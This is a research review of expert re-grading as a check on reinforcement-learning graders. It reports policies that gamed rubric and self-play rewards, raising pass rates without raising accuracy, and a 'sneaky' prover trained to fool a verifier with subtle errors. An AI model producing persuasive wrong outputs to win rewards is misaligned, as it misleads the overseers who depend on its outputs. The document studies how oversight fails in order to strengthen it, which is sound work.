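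Outputs with known answers help, but they don't entirely remove the need for independent errors. Choi and colleagues give a formula for recovering an automatic grader's error rates from imperfect human labels. It requires known human error rates and assumes that the grader and the human err independently. In the late batch, the expert's true error rates are enough to recover the policy's 50% accuracy, but the formula would put the rubric grader's true positive rate at 140%. This impossible value is a useful sign that the grader and the expert share errors.

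### Experts who apply the same rubric

A grader and a physician who apply the same rubric can agree and both be wrong, because both can miss whatever the rubric omits.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of removing the rubric. They had three leading language models judge responses from the untrained model and from the final checkpoint of the medical run with the stronger training grader. The judges preferred the trained checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the responses without it.

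| Average score without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained model | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to whether a response included specific content, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 3.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether the content was correct. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation and did not test it by changing the rubrics.

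The instructions without the rubric were not neutral either. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several mistakes. They also based the factual correctness score on the number of false claims, so a long response would score lower than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. The result is therefore stronger evidence that instructions can reverse a verdict than that the untrained model was better.

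The conflict was smaller on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that has physician-written rubrics and gives more weight to avoiding faults. On 33% of the prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the trained checkpoint won under the rubric but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. With the original rubrics, the figure was 70%.

All of these judges were language models, which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge may share weaknesses with the training graders. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with physicians. But physicians who follow a rubric faithfully cannot record a fault it omits, so their knowledge of that fault would not affect the scores. A developer could check for such faults by asking some of the experts to judge the same outputs without the rubric and say what they think is wrong with each one.

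People may also apply a complete rubric too generously. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training grader gave credit that all three reference models refused. The grader had accepted part of a requirement as the whole, inferred something that the response never stated, or accepted a related point instead of the one required. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. The mistakes may come from matching long texts to short criteria, and tired experts could easily make them too.

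### How far experts agree in the first place

Experts often disagree about AI outputs even when no one has trained a policy against a grader. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four finished models gave to messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, they scored eight aspects of each response from 1 to 5.

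The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers conventionally regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement was lowest on how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist decided to give high marks only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

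The figures may make the disagreement look worse than it was. If the responses vary little in quality, the intraclass correlation will be low even when the ratings are close together. On average, the ratings were only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' mean.

Mathematicians agree more, but far from perfectly. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), several mathematicians independently graded models' answers to 18 research-level problems on a scale from 0 to 3. In 144 comparisons between two graders, the scores were identical 56.2% of the time and within one point 89.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.40. The graders agreed in 93.7% of cases on whether the final result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty.

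Ratings can reveal disagreement between experts, but not an error they share. When one psychiatrist gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2, the developer can see that there is a problem and ask them about it. The developer gets no such signal if both give a 4 to a response with a mistake that neither noticed.

Schmitt and colleagues found that some graders wrongly rejected a proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited was real. They also report that models' wrong proofs often rest on a single false claim presented as a well-known result. If only one of two graders trusts that claim, they will disagree, but if both trust it, they will agree on a wrong verdict.

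Developers usually respond to low agreement by tightening the rubric and training the experts to apply it the same way. This can remove real confusion, but it can also teach every expert to overlook the same faults. The psychiatrists would have agreed much more often if the rubric had told them to count any referral to a professional as sufficient, even if that standard was wrong.

### When to stop treating expert agreement as gold

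Several warning signs would justify no longer treating experts' verdicts as the gold signal. No study has established thresholds for them, so a developer would have to decide how much error is tolerable. Detecting some of them requires outputs from the training run that have been shown to be right or wrong without relying on the experts' verdicts, or outputs with deliberately planted errors. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

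- The experts accept clearly more of the known wrong outputs from a late checkpoint than from an early one. Their approval then means less than it did. In the worked example, an output that the expert accepted had a 91% chance of being right at the early checkpoint and a 56% chance at the late one.
- Agreement between the experts and an unchanged grader rises, but accuracy on problems with known answers does not. If the policy were really improving, accuracy should rise as well, so shared errors become a likely explanation.
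- Two experts accept the same wrong outputs more often than their separate error rates predict. If each accepts 20% of wrong outputs, independent experts would both accept 4%. If they both accept 12%, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and together they provide only about 1.3 effective votes. Kohli suggests caution when the effective votes number less than half of the judges, but with only two experts that can never happen, so small panels need a stricter rule.
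- Experts who work without the rubric prefer a different checkpoint from experts who use it. The instructions are then deciding the result, and agreement between the grader and the experts with the rubric may only show that both followed the same instructions.
- The experts cannot say how they checked the claims on which an output's correctness depends. Their acceptance then shows that the output was plausible, which is also what may have earned it a high reward.
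- The reward model learned from the same experts' verdicts, or the experts wrote the rubric. Training has then favoured outputs that fit their particular judgment, so they are no longer an independent check. Experts who had no part in designing the reward would be a better choice, though they may still share the first group's blind spots.
- The experts disagree so much that the choice of expert changes which checkpoint comes out ahead. A match with the grader then depends partly on whom the developer happened to hire. The remedy is to settle what the experts should be judging, because more training of the policy or the grader would only fit one expert's standard.

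## Verification tasks that do not depend on how an answer reads

Experts who can no longer reliably judge answers by reading them may still be reliable at other tasks. A physician who reads the response recommending 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg may find its justification persuasive. But a second physician who sees only the patient's details can work out a dose, which a colleague can then compare with the response. The error goes undetected only if the second physician also arrives at 50 mg.

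In a verification task, a grader establishes something independently instead of judging how an answer reads. Experts can check an output's claims one at a time, or use a critic model to find places worth checking. Developers still need to know how many errors graders miss, which they can measure by planting errors in the outputs.

### Solve first, then compare

In this procedure, the expert answers the question without seeing the response and records the answer in an agreed form, such as a dose, a diagnosis or a number. Someone else, or a simple program, accepts the response if its answer matches the expert's.

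The best evidence comes from language models used in place of human graders. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts, a method known as self-play. The model wrote four answers to each school-level word problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers it had accepted than those it had rejected. Zhou separately compared the final answers with the dataset's solutions.

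On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate showed no significant change. The wrong answers also misled judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
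| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, yet it passed 55% of the wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have passed 47%. These figures come from the training run with the mildest result, and the average over three runs was 65%. Using the panel as the training reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%.

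The answer format Zhou required weakened the policy by suppressing its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84%, and after training the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points. A pass rate cannot exceed accuracy by more than the share of outputs that are wrong, so the risk of overstating accuracy is greatest on problems that the policy usually fails.

On a sample of 128 problems, a judge told to solve each problem itself and reject when uncertain still had a false positive rate of 0.719. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before any comparison, with the response still in view, and counted the response as accepted only if the two answers matched. The false positive rate fell to 0.012. When Zhou hid the response entirely, the rate was the same on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

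Zhou attributes the drop to having the judge commit to an answer first, but the acceptance rule also changed. The verdict now depended on whether the response matched the judge's answer, so the judge could no longer work out the right answer and then accept a response that gave a different one. A higher token limit may also have helped in some of the experiments. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems could write 2,048 tokens, while the judges that scored responses could write only 256.

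### Why committing first limits the error rate

Suppose an output is wrong. A grader who solves the problem independently accepts it only by giving the same wrong answer, which means making an error. So the grader cannot accept wrong outputs more often than they make errors on the same problems:

false positive rate = P(own answer = the output's wrong answer) ≤ P(own answer is wrong) = 1 − own accuracy

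Zhou's judge solved the problems with 93% accuracy, so its false positive rate could be at most 7%. The actual rate was about 1%, because two solvers who are both wrong usually get different numbers. On a yes-or-no question they always give the same wrong answer, so the false positive rate equals the grader's error rate.

Better prose cannot raise this ceiling, but it can rise if the policy starts getting different problems wrong. If the remaining errors fall on problems that experts also find hard, experts will be less accurate on those problems than in general, and the ceiling depends on that lower accuracy. The procedure also rejects a correct output whenever the expert gets the problem wrong, which lowers the true positive rate.

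The inequality can be used to test experts who do read the outputs. Suppose they accept 30% of a set of wrong outputs, while equally qualified experts who never saw those outputs solve 90% of the same problems. If the first group had solved the problems independently, they would have accepted at most 10% of the wrong outputs. So either the outputs influenced them or they didn't really solve the problems.

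Zhou also used the blind-solving verdict as the training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy did not improve. With the Gemma policy, ordinary self-play raised the pass rate without raising accuracy in three of five runs. The blind-solving reward prevented this in all three runs that used it.

Having a grader commit to its own solution first can make grading worse when the grader cannot solve the problem. In a programming experiment without training, Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then selected the programs that a judge preferred. When the small model was its own judge, the share of selected programs it accepted was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. Committing first widened this gap to 64 points, because most of the model's own solutions were wrong. For a larger judge,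 committing first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23. Even a capable judge cannot just check whether a program matches its own solution, because two correct programs can look quite different.

### What would have to be true of experts

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on experts with outputs from a training run. The inequality applies to people too, but a developer would have to show that certain conditions hold:

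- The experts can solve the problems that the policy gets wrong. If they solve only 60% of them, the ceiling is 40%, which guarantees very little.
- They commit before they see the output or learn what it recommends.
- The answers are short enough to compare mechanically. If someone has to decide whether two treatment plans are equivalent, the wording may influence that decision.
- The committed answer decides the verdict, even if the output makes the expert want to change it.

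The last condition matters because experts sometimes revise sound judgments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier one. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. The experts had two weeks to forget their first answers, so the study did not test the effect of committing to an answer. But it does suggest that being able to reach the right answer alone offers little protection if the expert can change it later.

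In a randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who got an AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who got it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI scored 87% on its own, so clinicians had few errors to resist, and an average over all cases is a weak measure of how they handled those errors. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

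Solving a problem before grading it also checks only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 195 people in the United States each solved three school mathematics problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. Some of those solutions had a correct answer but flawed reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving problems | 80.8% |
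| Grading solutions with sound reasoning and a right answer | 83.1% |
| Grading solutions with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading solutions with flawed reasoning and a right answer | 74.5% |

The participants performed close to chance when the flaw was a missing step. In one such problem, Henry stops after 20 miles of a 60-mile ride and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives the distance left after the first stop as 40 miles, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. Someone who solved the problem and compared answers would accept the solution, because 25 is correct. Perhaps many readers fill in the missing step without noticing, or don't regard its absence as an error.

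Language models were often worse at detecting flawed solutions with right answers. Of the nine that Sun and colleagues tested, the best detected 83.4% and the weakest only 25.2%. The models often solved the problem, found that the answers agreed, and then missed or accepted the faulty steps. An expert who has just confirmed an answer might do the same. A developer who needs to know whether the reasoning is sound should therefore have it checked by people who did not check the answer, preferably with the final answer removed.

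The study also found that people took significantly longer to solve problems than to grade solutions. At 80.8% accuracy, graders who solved each problem independently and compared answers would accept at most about 19% of wrong solutions, which is roughly the rate at which participants accepted them by reading. The actual rate would probably be well below 19%, since wrong answers seldom coincide. But when errors are ordinary and people can already spot most of them, the extra work helps less than it did for Zhou's judge.

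### Check the claims one at a time

Many outputs have no single answer to check. A reply about chest pain, for example, may contain twenty factual statements and several pieces of advice. Experts can split such a reply into separate claims and check each one outside the surrounding argument, by looking for a source or repeating the calculation. This keeps a fluent paragraph from making a false sentence seem credible.

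Jain and colleagues asked raters from an online recruitment platform to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They showed different groups of raters different parts of its output. The most informative results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low. The raters judged these sentences more accurately than the fact-checker did.

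Raters working alone were right on 69.3% of these sentences, and those who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 73.3%. No other form of help produced a significant overall gain. When the fact-checker's verdict was correct, the evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help.

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. The raters seem to have used quotations to help them judge for themselves, but deferred to the verdict when they were given one.

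In a later round with more practised raters, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy. The raters were not experts in the subjects, so specialists might gain even less from help with searching. The reference labels also came from human raters, though ones the researchers considered highly reliable.

Claim checking is slow. In the main comparison, raters judged an average of 14.2 sentences an hour. At that speed, one person would need almost an hour and a half to check a reply with twenty factual sentences.

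A more basic weakness of checking claims one by one is that it misses what the output leaves out. If a reply omits a dangerous drug interaction, an expert could verify every sentence and still approve a harmful answer. To catch omissions, someone has to list what a good reply must contain before reading the one under review. Checking claims separately can also miss a conclusion that does not follow from them, even when they are all true.

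Searching for a source isn't necessarily independent either, because people can search for confirmation. In *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), participants read long answers written by GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. An expert who searches for the drug's name and the output's figure of "50 mg" may find a page that gives that number for a different condition. Searching for the recommended dose without that figure would be closer to solving the problem before seeing the output.

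For programs and calculations, the expert can run the work. A few successful tests are weak evidence, however, if the program fails only on unusual inputs. If a program fails on a share *f* of the inputs that a tester might choose, the probability that it passes *n* independently chosen tests is:

probability of passing every test = (1 − *f*)^*n*

A program that fails on half of the inputs an evaluator might test has a 3% chance of passing five tests, while one that fails on 5% of them has a 77% chance. Training on simple tests removes failures on simple inputs first, which helps explain how wrong programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote in Wen and colleagues' study.

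More tests of the same kind help only slowly. With *f* at 5%, a tester would need 45 of them to bring the program's chance of passing every test below 10%. It is more efficient to use the problem statement to choose difficult inputs, such as very long or extreme ones, before opening the program. The tester can also write a slow but simple program that tries every possibility, treat its results as their own answers, and compare them with the original program's results on thousands of random inputs.

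### Plant known errors

Experts can do any of these checks badly, so developers need to measure how often experts miss errors. One way is to take correct outputs, alter each one to make it wrong, and mix these with ordinary outputs before the experts grade them. The share of altered outputs that the experts accept estimates their false positive rate. The share they accept of the correct outputs left unaltered in the same collection gives their true positive rate.

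Suppose experts catch 45 of 60 planted errors. Their miss rate is 15/60, or 25%, and the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.11

The real miss rate for errors of this kind could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 36%. Halving that range would take 240 planted errors instead of 60. At ten minutes per output, even 60 takes ten hours of expert time, and the developer has to repeat the work at each checkpoint of interest.

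The result can go into the earlier correction for accuracy, which subtracts the false positive rate from both the acceptance rate and the true positive rate, then divides the first result by the second. Suppose experts accept 80% of a late checkpoint's outputs and their true positive rate is 0.95. The answer depends heavily on whether the developer uses a current false positive rate of 0.40 or an outdated one of 0.10:

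| False positive rate in the formula | Estimated accuracy | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (outdated) | 0.70 / 0.85 = 82% | 2% |
| 0.40 (current) | 0.40 / 0.55 = 73% | 14% |

The two accuracy estimates differ by nine points, but the difference in the last column is more serious. A developer relying on the old rate would expect one in 45 accepted outputs to be wrong, when the actual figure is about one in seven.

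Experiments with planted errors suggest that miss rates can be high. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes one in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to assess three papers, each with nine major errors added. Reviewers found 2.6 on average. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the averages for each paper ranged from 2.58 to 3.0, so reviewers missed at least two thirds of the errors on average. Some may have noticed more errors but not reported them once they had found enough to reject the paper.

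*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They rarely revised their own ratings of the videos, sometimes not even after catching an error. A developer should therefore plant errors in the same task that produces the graders' verdicts, using the same form and instructions.

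Planting a dozen mistakes in one output would put any reader on guard and affect the test's result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests language models on scientific papers, spreads twelve errors over three copies of each paper and keeps a clean copy to count false alarms. The errors range from subtle to blatant, and the researchers acknowledge that this mixture may not match the errors that occur naturally.

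For expert re-grading, that mismatch could make the miss rate look too low. Changing one number in a sound response often leaves a contradiction elsewhere in the text, and people who invent errors tend to choose familiar ones that reviewers know to look for. But the wrong outputs that a policy learns to produce have already earned a high reward, and training may have removed the usual signs of a mistake. If experts miss 25% of planted errors but 40% of the policy's own, using the planted-error rate for the correction in the example above would give an accuracy of 79% when the true figure is 73%.

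Reusing one set of planted errors throughout training would show whether the experts had become more careless, but the miss rate on that set would stay the same even if the policy's own errors had become far more convincing. Developers should plant new errors in outputs from each checkpoint. They could also write many altered versions and keep only those that the training grader accepts, which imitates part of the selection in training. Real errors from the run that were exposed by solving the problem first or by hidden tests would be better still.

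Planted errors should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI systems. Together, the systems found 93 of the errors, and the other seven were all passages that Litvak had deleted. Like the near-chance results on missing steps in mathematics, this suggests that a test made up only of false statements would overestimate how well a reviewer finds errors.

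### Help from critics and debate

A critic model flags possible errors in an output, and the expert decides whether they are real. In a debate, two models generate arguments for different answers, and a judge chooses between the answers. Both methods can direct experts to evidence they would have missed, but both also give experts more persuasive text to read.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied model-written critiques of summaries, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues extended the method to code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics helped people find flaws in both settings but sometimes invented problems. According to Jain and colleagues, McAleese's critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

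In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But Recchia and colleagues report that when a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, stronger models made judges less accurate. An opponent that can expose a bad argument therefore seems important.

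More recent experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judging disputed claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants were not experts, and about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

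The 16-point rise in accuracy overstates the support for debate. Each question had two possible answers, so accuracy would have risen from 41.3% towards 50% if people had simply abandoned their first choice and guessed. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. If that was the group's size, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points and is hard to distinguish from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

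Recchia and colleagues tested a situation closer to expert re-grading, in which people know that a model is usually right. They recruited 192 people to answer questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could talk to a language model that answered three quarters of the questions correctly. They answered 71% correctly, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by copying the model every time.

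Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result replicates, showing both sides could be more useful for grading than for giving advice, because a grader has to find the errors.

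In Jain's fact-checking experiment, by contrast, a single round of opposing arguments did not improve accuracy, and raters did significantly better with search results and quotations alone. A critic that gives a location and a source therefore seems safer than one that gives a conclusion. The expert should still check the output, and should not treat a lack of criticism as evidence that it is right.

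Developers can test a critic by planting errors in outputs and having experts grade them with and without the critic's help. They should also include correct outputs, because experts who believe a critic's invented objections will reject good work. Suppose a critic reduces the share of wrong outputs that experts accept from 40% to 20%, but also reduces the share of correct outputs they accept from 95% to 75%. If half the outputs are correct, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 30% to 21%, but the experts reject five times as many correct outputs.

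## Time limits and outputs that are hard to read

Graders often don't have time to solve a problem before grading an answer to it, or to check twenty claims one by one. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes the Guardian's account of a rater of Google's models whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more.

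### Two uses of a time limit

Wen and colleagues distinguish between expert judgment without a time limit, which they treat as the truth but consider too expensive to collect at scale, and the ratings that developers usually collect, which come from people with limited time. They set limits of three and ten minutes to produce ratings of the second kind. With an hour per output, the evaluators might have made fewer mistakes, but the experiment would have revealed less about the errors in ordinary, hurried labelling.

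A published experiment may have used a three-minute limit to expose graders' mistakes. A developer who copies that limit for expert re-grading introduces a fault, because any mistakes the experts make for lack of time become part of the gold signal.

A fixed time limit also becomes stricter if training makes outputs longer. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses nearly tripled in length. An expert with ten minutes per response would have had almost five minutes per thousand characters at the start of training, but less than two at the end.

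### Right answers that people struggle to check

In the main study of legibility, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. In the baseline experiment, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and began to include several methods for each question. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

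The researchers then asked contractors to judge solutions from the starting model and from two later checkpoints. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them to ignore language problems and to guess if time ran out. The contractors judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably.

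In this experiment, a program rewarded the policy for correctness by comparing each final answer with the known one. Sounding convincing did not increase the reward, so persuasion is an unlikely explanation. The reward also did not depend on whether anyone could follow the solution, and the policy drifted away from the human-written style it had started with. A more likely explanation is therefore that the solutions became harder to follow. If so, experts could get worse at checking outputs even when the reward is always accurate.

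It is harder to say how much worse. The full human study, which also covered the training method described below, collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, so chance is not the main concern. But the researchers used only problems on which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions in 128 attempts. A better model solves the easy problems every time, so the problems left for it are probably also harder to judge.

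The study also reports the contractors' overall accuracy, not their false positive rate. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the two are related as follows:

accuracy of verdicts = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

A ten-point fall in accuracy could mean that contractors accepted wrong solutions 20 points more often, or that they rejected correct ones 20 points more often because they couldn't follow them. Both make expert re-grading less useful, but only the first lets more wrong solutions through.

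The result does not necessarily conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that a correctness reward misled programmers much less than a weak one did. The contractors could only read, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code, which works just as well when the code is unreadable.

### A game that rewards checkable solutions

To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge correctly. They hoped that solutions a small model could check would be easier for people to check too. The training runs in rounds:

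1. The researchers divide the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
2. They train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. In the opening round, all the solutions come from the starting model.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigns it one of two roles at random. The "helpful" prover earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover earns it for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
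4. They add solutions from the new provers to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting weights, and begin another round.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier wrong solutions that fooled the previous verifier. As the new verifier learns to reject them, the helpful prover has to write solutions that look different from convincing wrong ones.

The reward is based on comparing solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier scores four solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The two below the average each receive a reward of −1, whether the prover is helpful or sneaky. The top solution is 1.5 above the average and the next is 0.5 above it. If the top solution is wrong and the next is right, the helpful prover receives −1.5 and 0.5 for them, and the sneaky prover receives 1.5 and −0.5. The helpful prover therefore receives its largest penalty for the most convincing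 error.

An alternative reward that put correctness ahead of the verifier's score worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about mathematics.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

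The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused these results. If the pattern is real, using the most capable available model as a grader would do little to make a policy write in a way that people can check.

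The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one late example, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution is orderly throughout, but it gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons needed from three to four, and each person's share from $75 to $100.

Contractors also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. It had only ten contractors, who had a one-minute time limit and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, though practice should have made the later rounds easier. The finding that the helpful prover became more legible comes from the larger study, which randomized the order.

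### Later work on legibility

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form while keeping the same answer. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the original game. Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people. If a developer used a rewriting model like this in expert re-grading, the experts would judge its text instead of the policy's, and the rewrite might leave out an error in the original reasoning.

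*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) had a policy write each solution during training jointly with a frozen copy of the original model, using a coin flip to choose which of them wrote each word. When the two later took turns writing whole reasoning steps, their joint score was 99.8% of what the policy achieved alone, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. The original model could also predict the policy's reasoning more easily. But predictable reasoning may still be hard to check, because a reader may miss an error that looks like the expected next step.

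Two other studies confirm that rewarding right answers does not reliably produce reasoning that others can use:

- Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether another model reached the same answer from a policy's reasoning with and without seeing the question. Training made the reasoning less self-sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding rewards for the quality of the reasoning corrected this without reducing accuracy.
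- Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and asked them to finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The comparison covered only problems that all the strong models had solved, so it does not show how well anyone would catch their errors.

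The readers in both studies were language models. Many chatbots also hide this kind of reasoning from users, and an expert who grades only the final response would never have to read it.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, came closer to expert re-grading by testing whether a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer. They examined wrong answers that language-model raters had accepted before seeing any explanation. When the raters saw explanations from an early version of one model, they rejected 71.7% of these answers. After the model was trained on preferences between responses, they rejected 60.2%. The researchers suggest that more fluent explanations had removed cues to the errors. If so, the explanations misled the raters by being persuasive, not by being hard to read. The researchers also tested 19 students, who were right 83.6% of the time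 with the answer alone and 80.9% with an explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Whether more time helps

There is little direct evidence that experts grade more accurately when given more time. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers used all of their three minutes and programmers used nearly all of their ten. Both groups might have caught more errors with more time, but the experiment cannot show how many.

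The reading task's answer key came from panels that had no time limit and never saw the policy's arguments. Their reliability could come from the extra time, from their independence or from combining several opinions, so it doesn't show that more time solves the problem. To separate time from independence, researchers could give some readers three minutes and others thirty, and show the argument to only half of each group.

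A few experiments have varied the time available to people using AI advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) appears to report on the pathology experiment described earlier. The experts made half of their tumour-cell estimates under a ten-second countdown and half without one. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 estimates under each condition, but those estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

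Removing the countdown therefore made the mistakes smaller but no less frequent, although with so few cases the experiment could have missed a change of up to about four percentage points. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) similarly found that time pressure slightly reduced accuracy and made people rely more on AI advice.

When experts read a response may matter as much as how much time they have in total. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision. The extra time substantially improved the essays of those who began without a chatbot, but barely helped those who had one from the start. Writing is only loosely comparable to grading, but the result suggests that experts may benefit more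 from extra time before they read a response than after.

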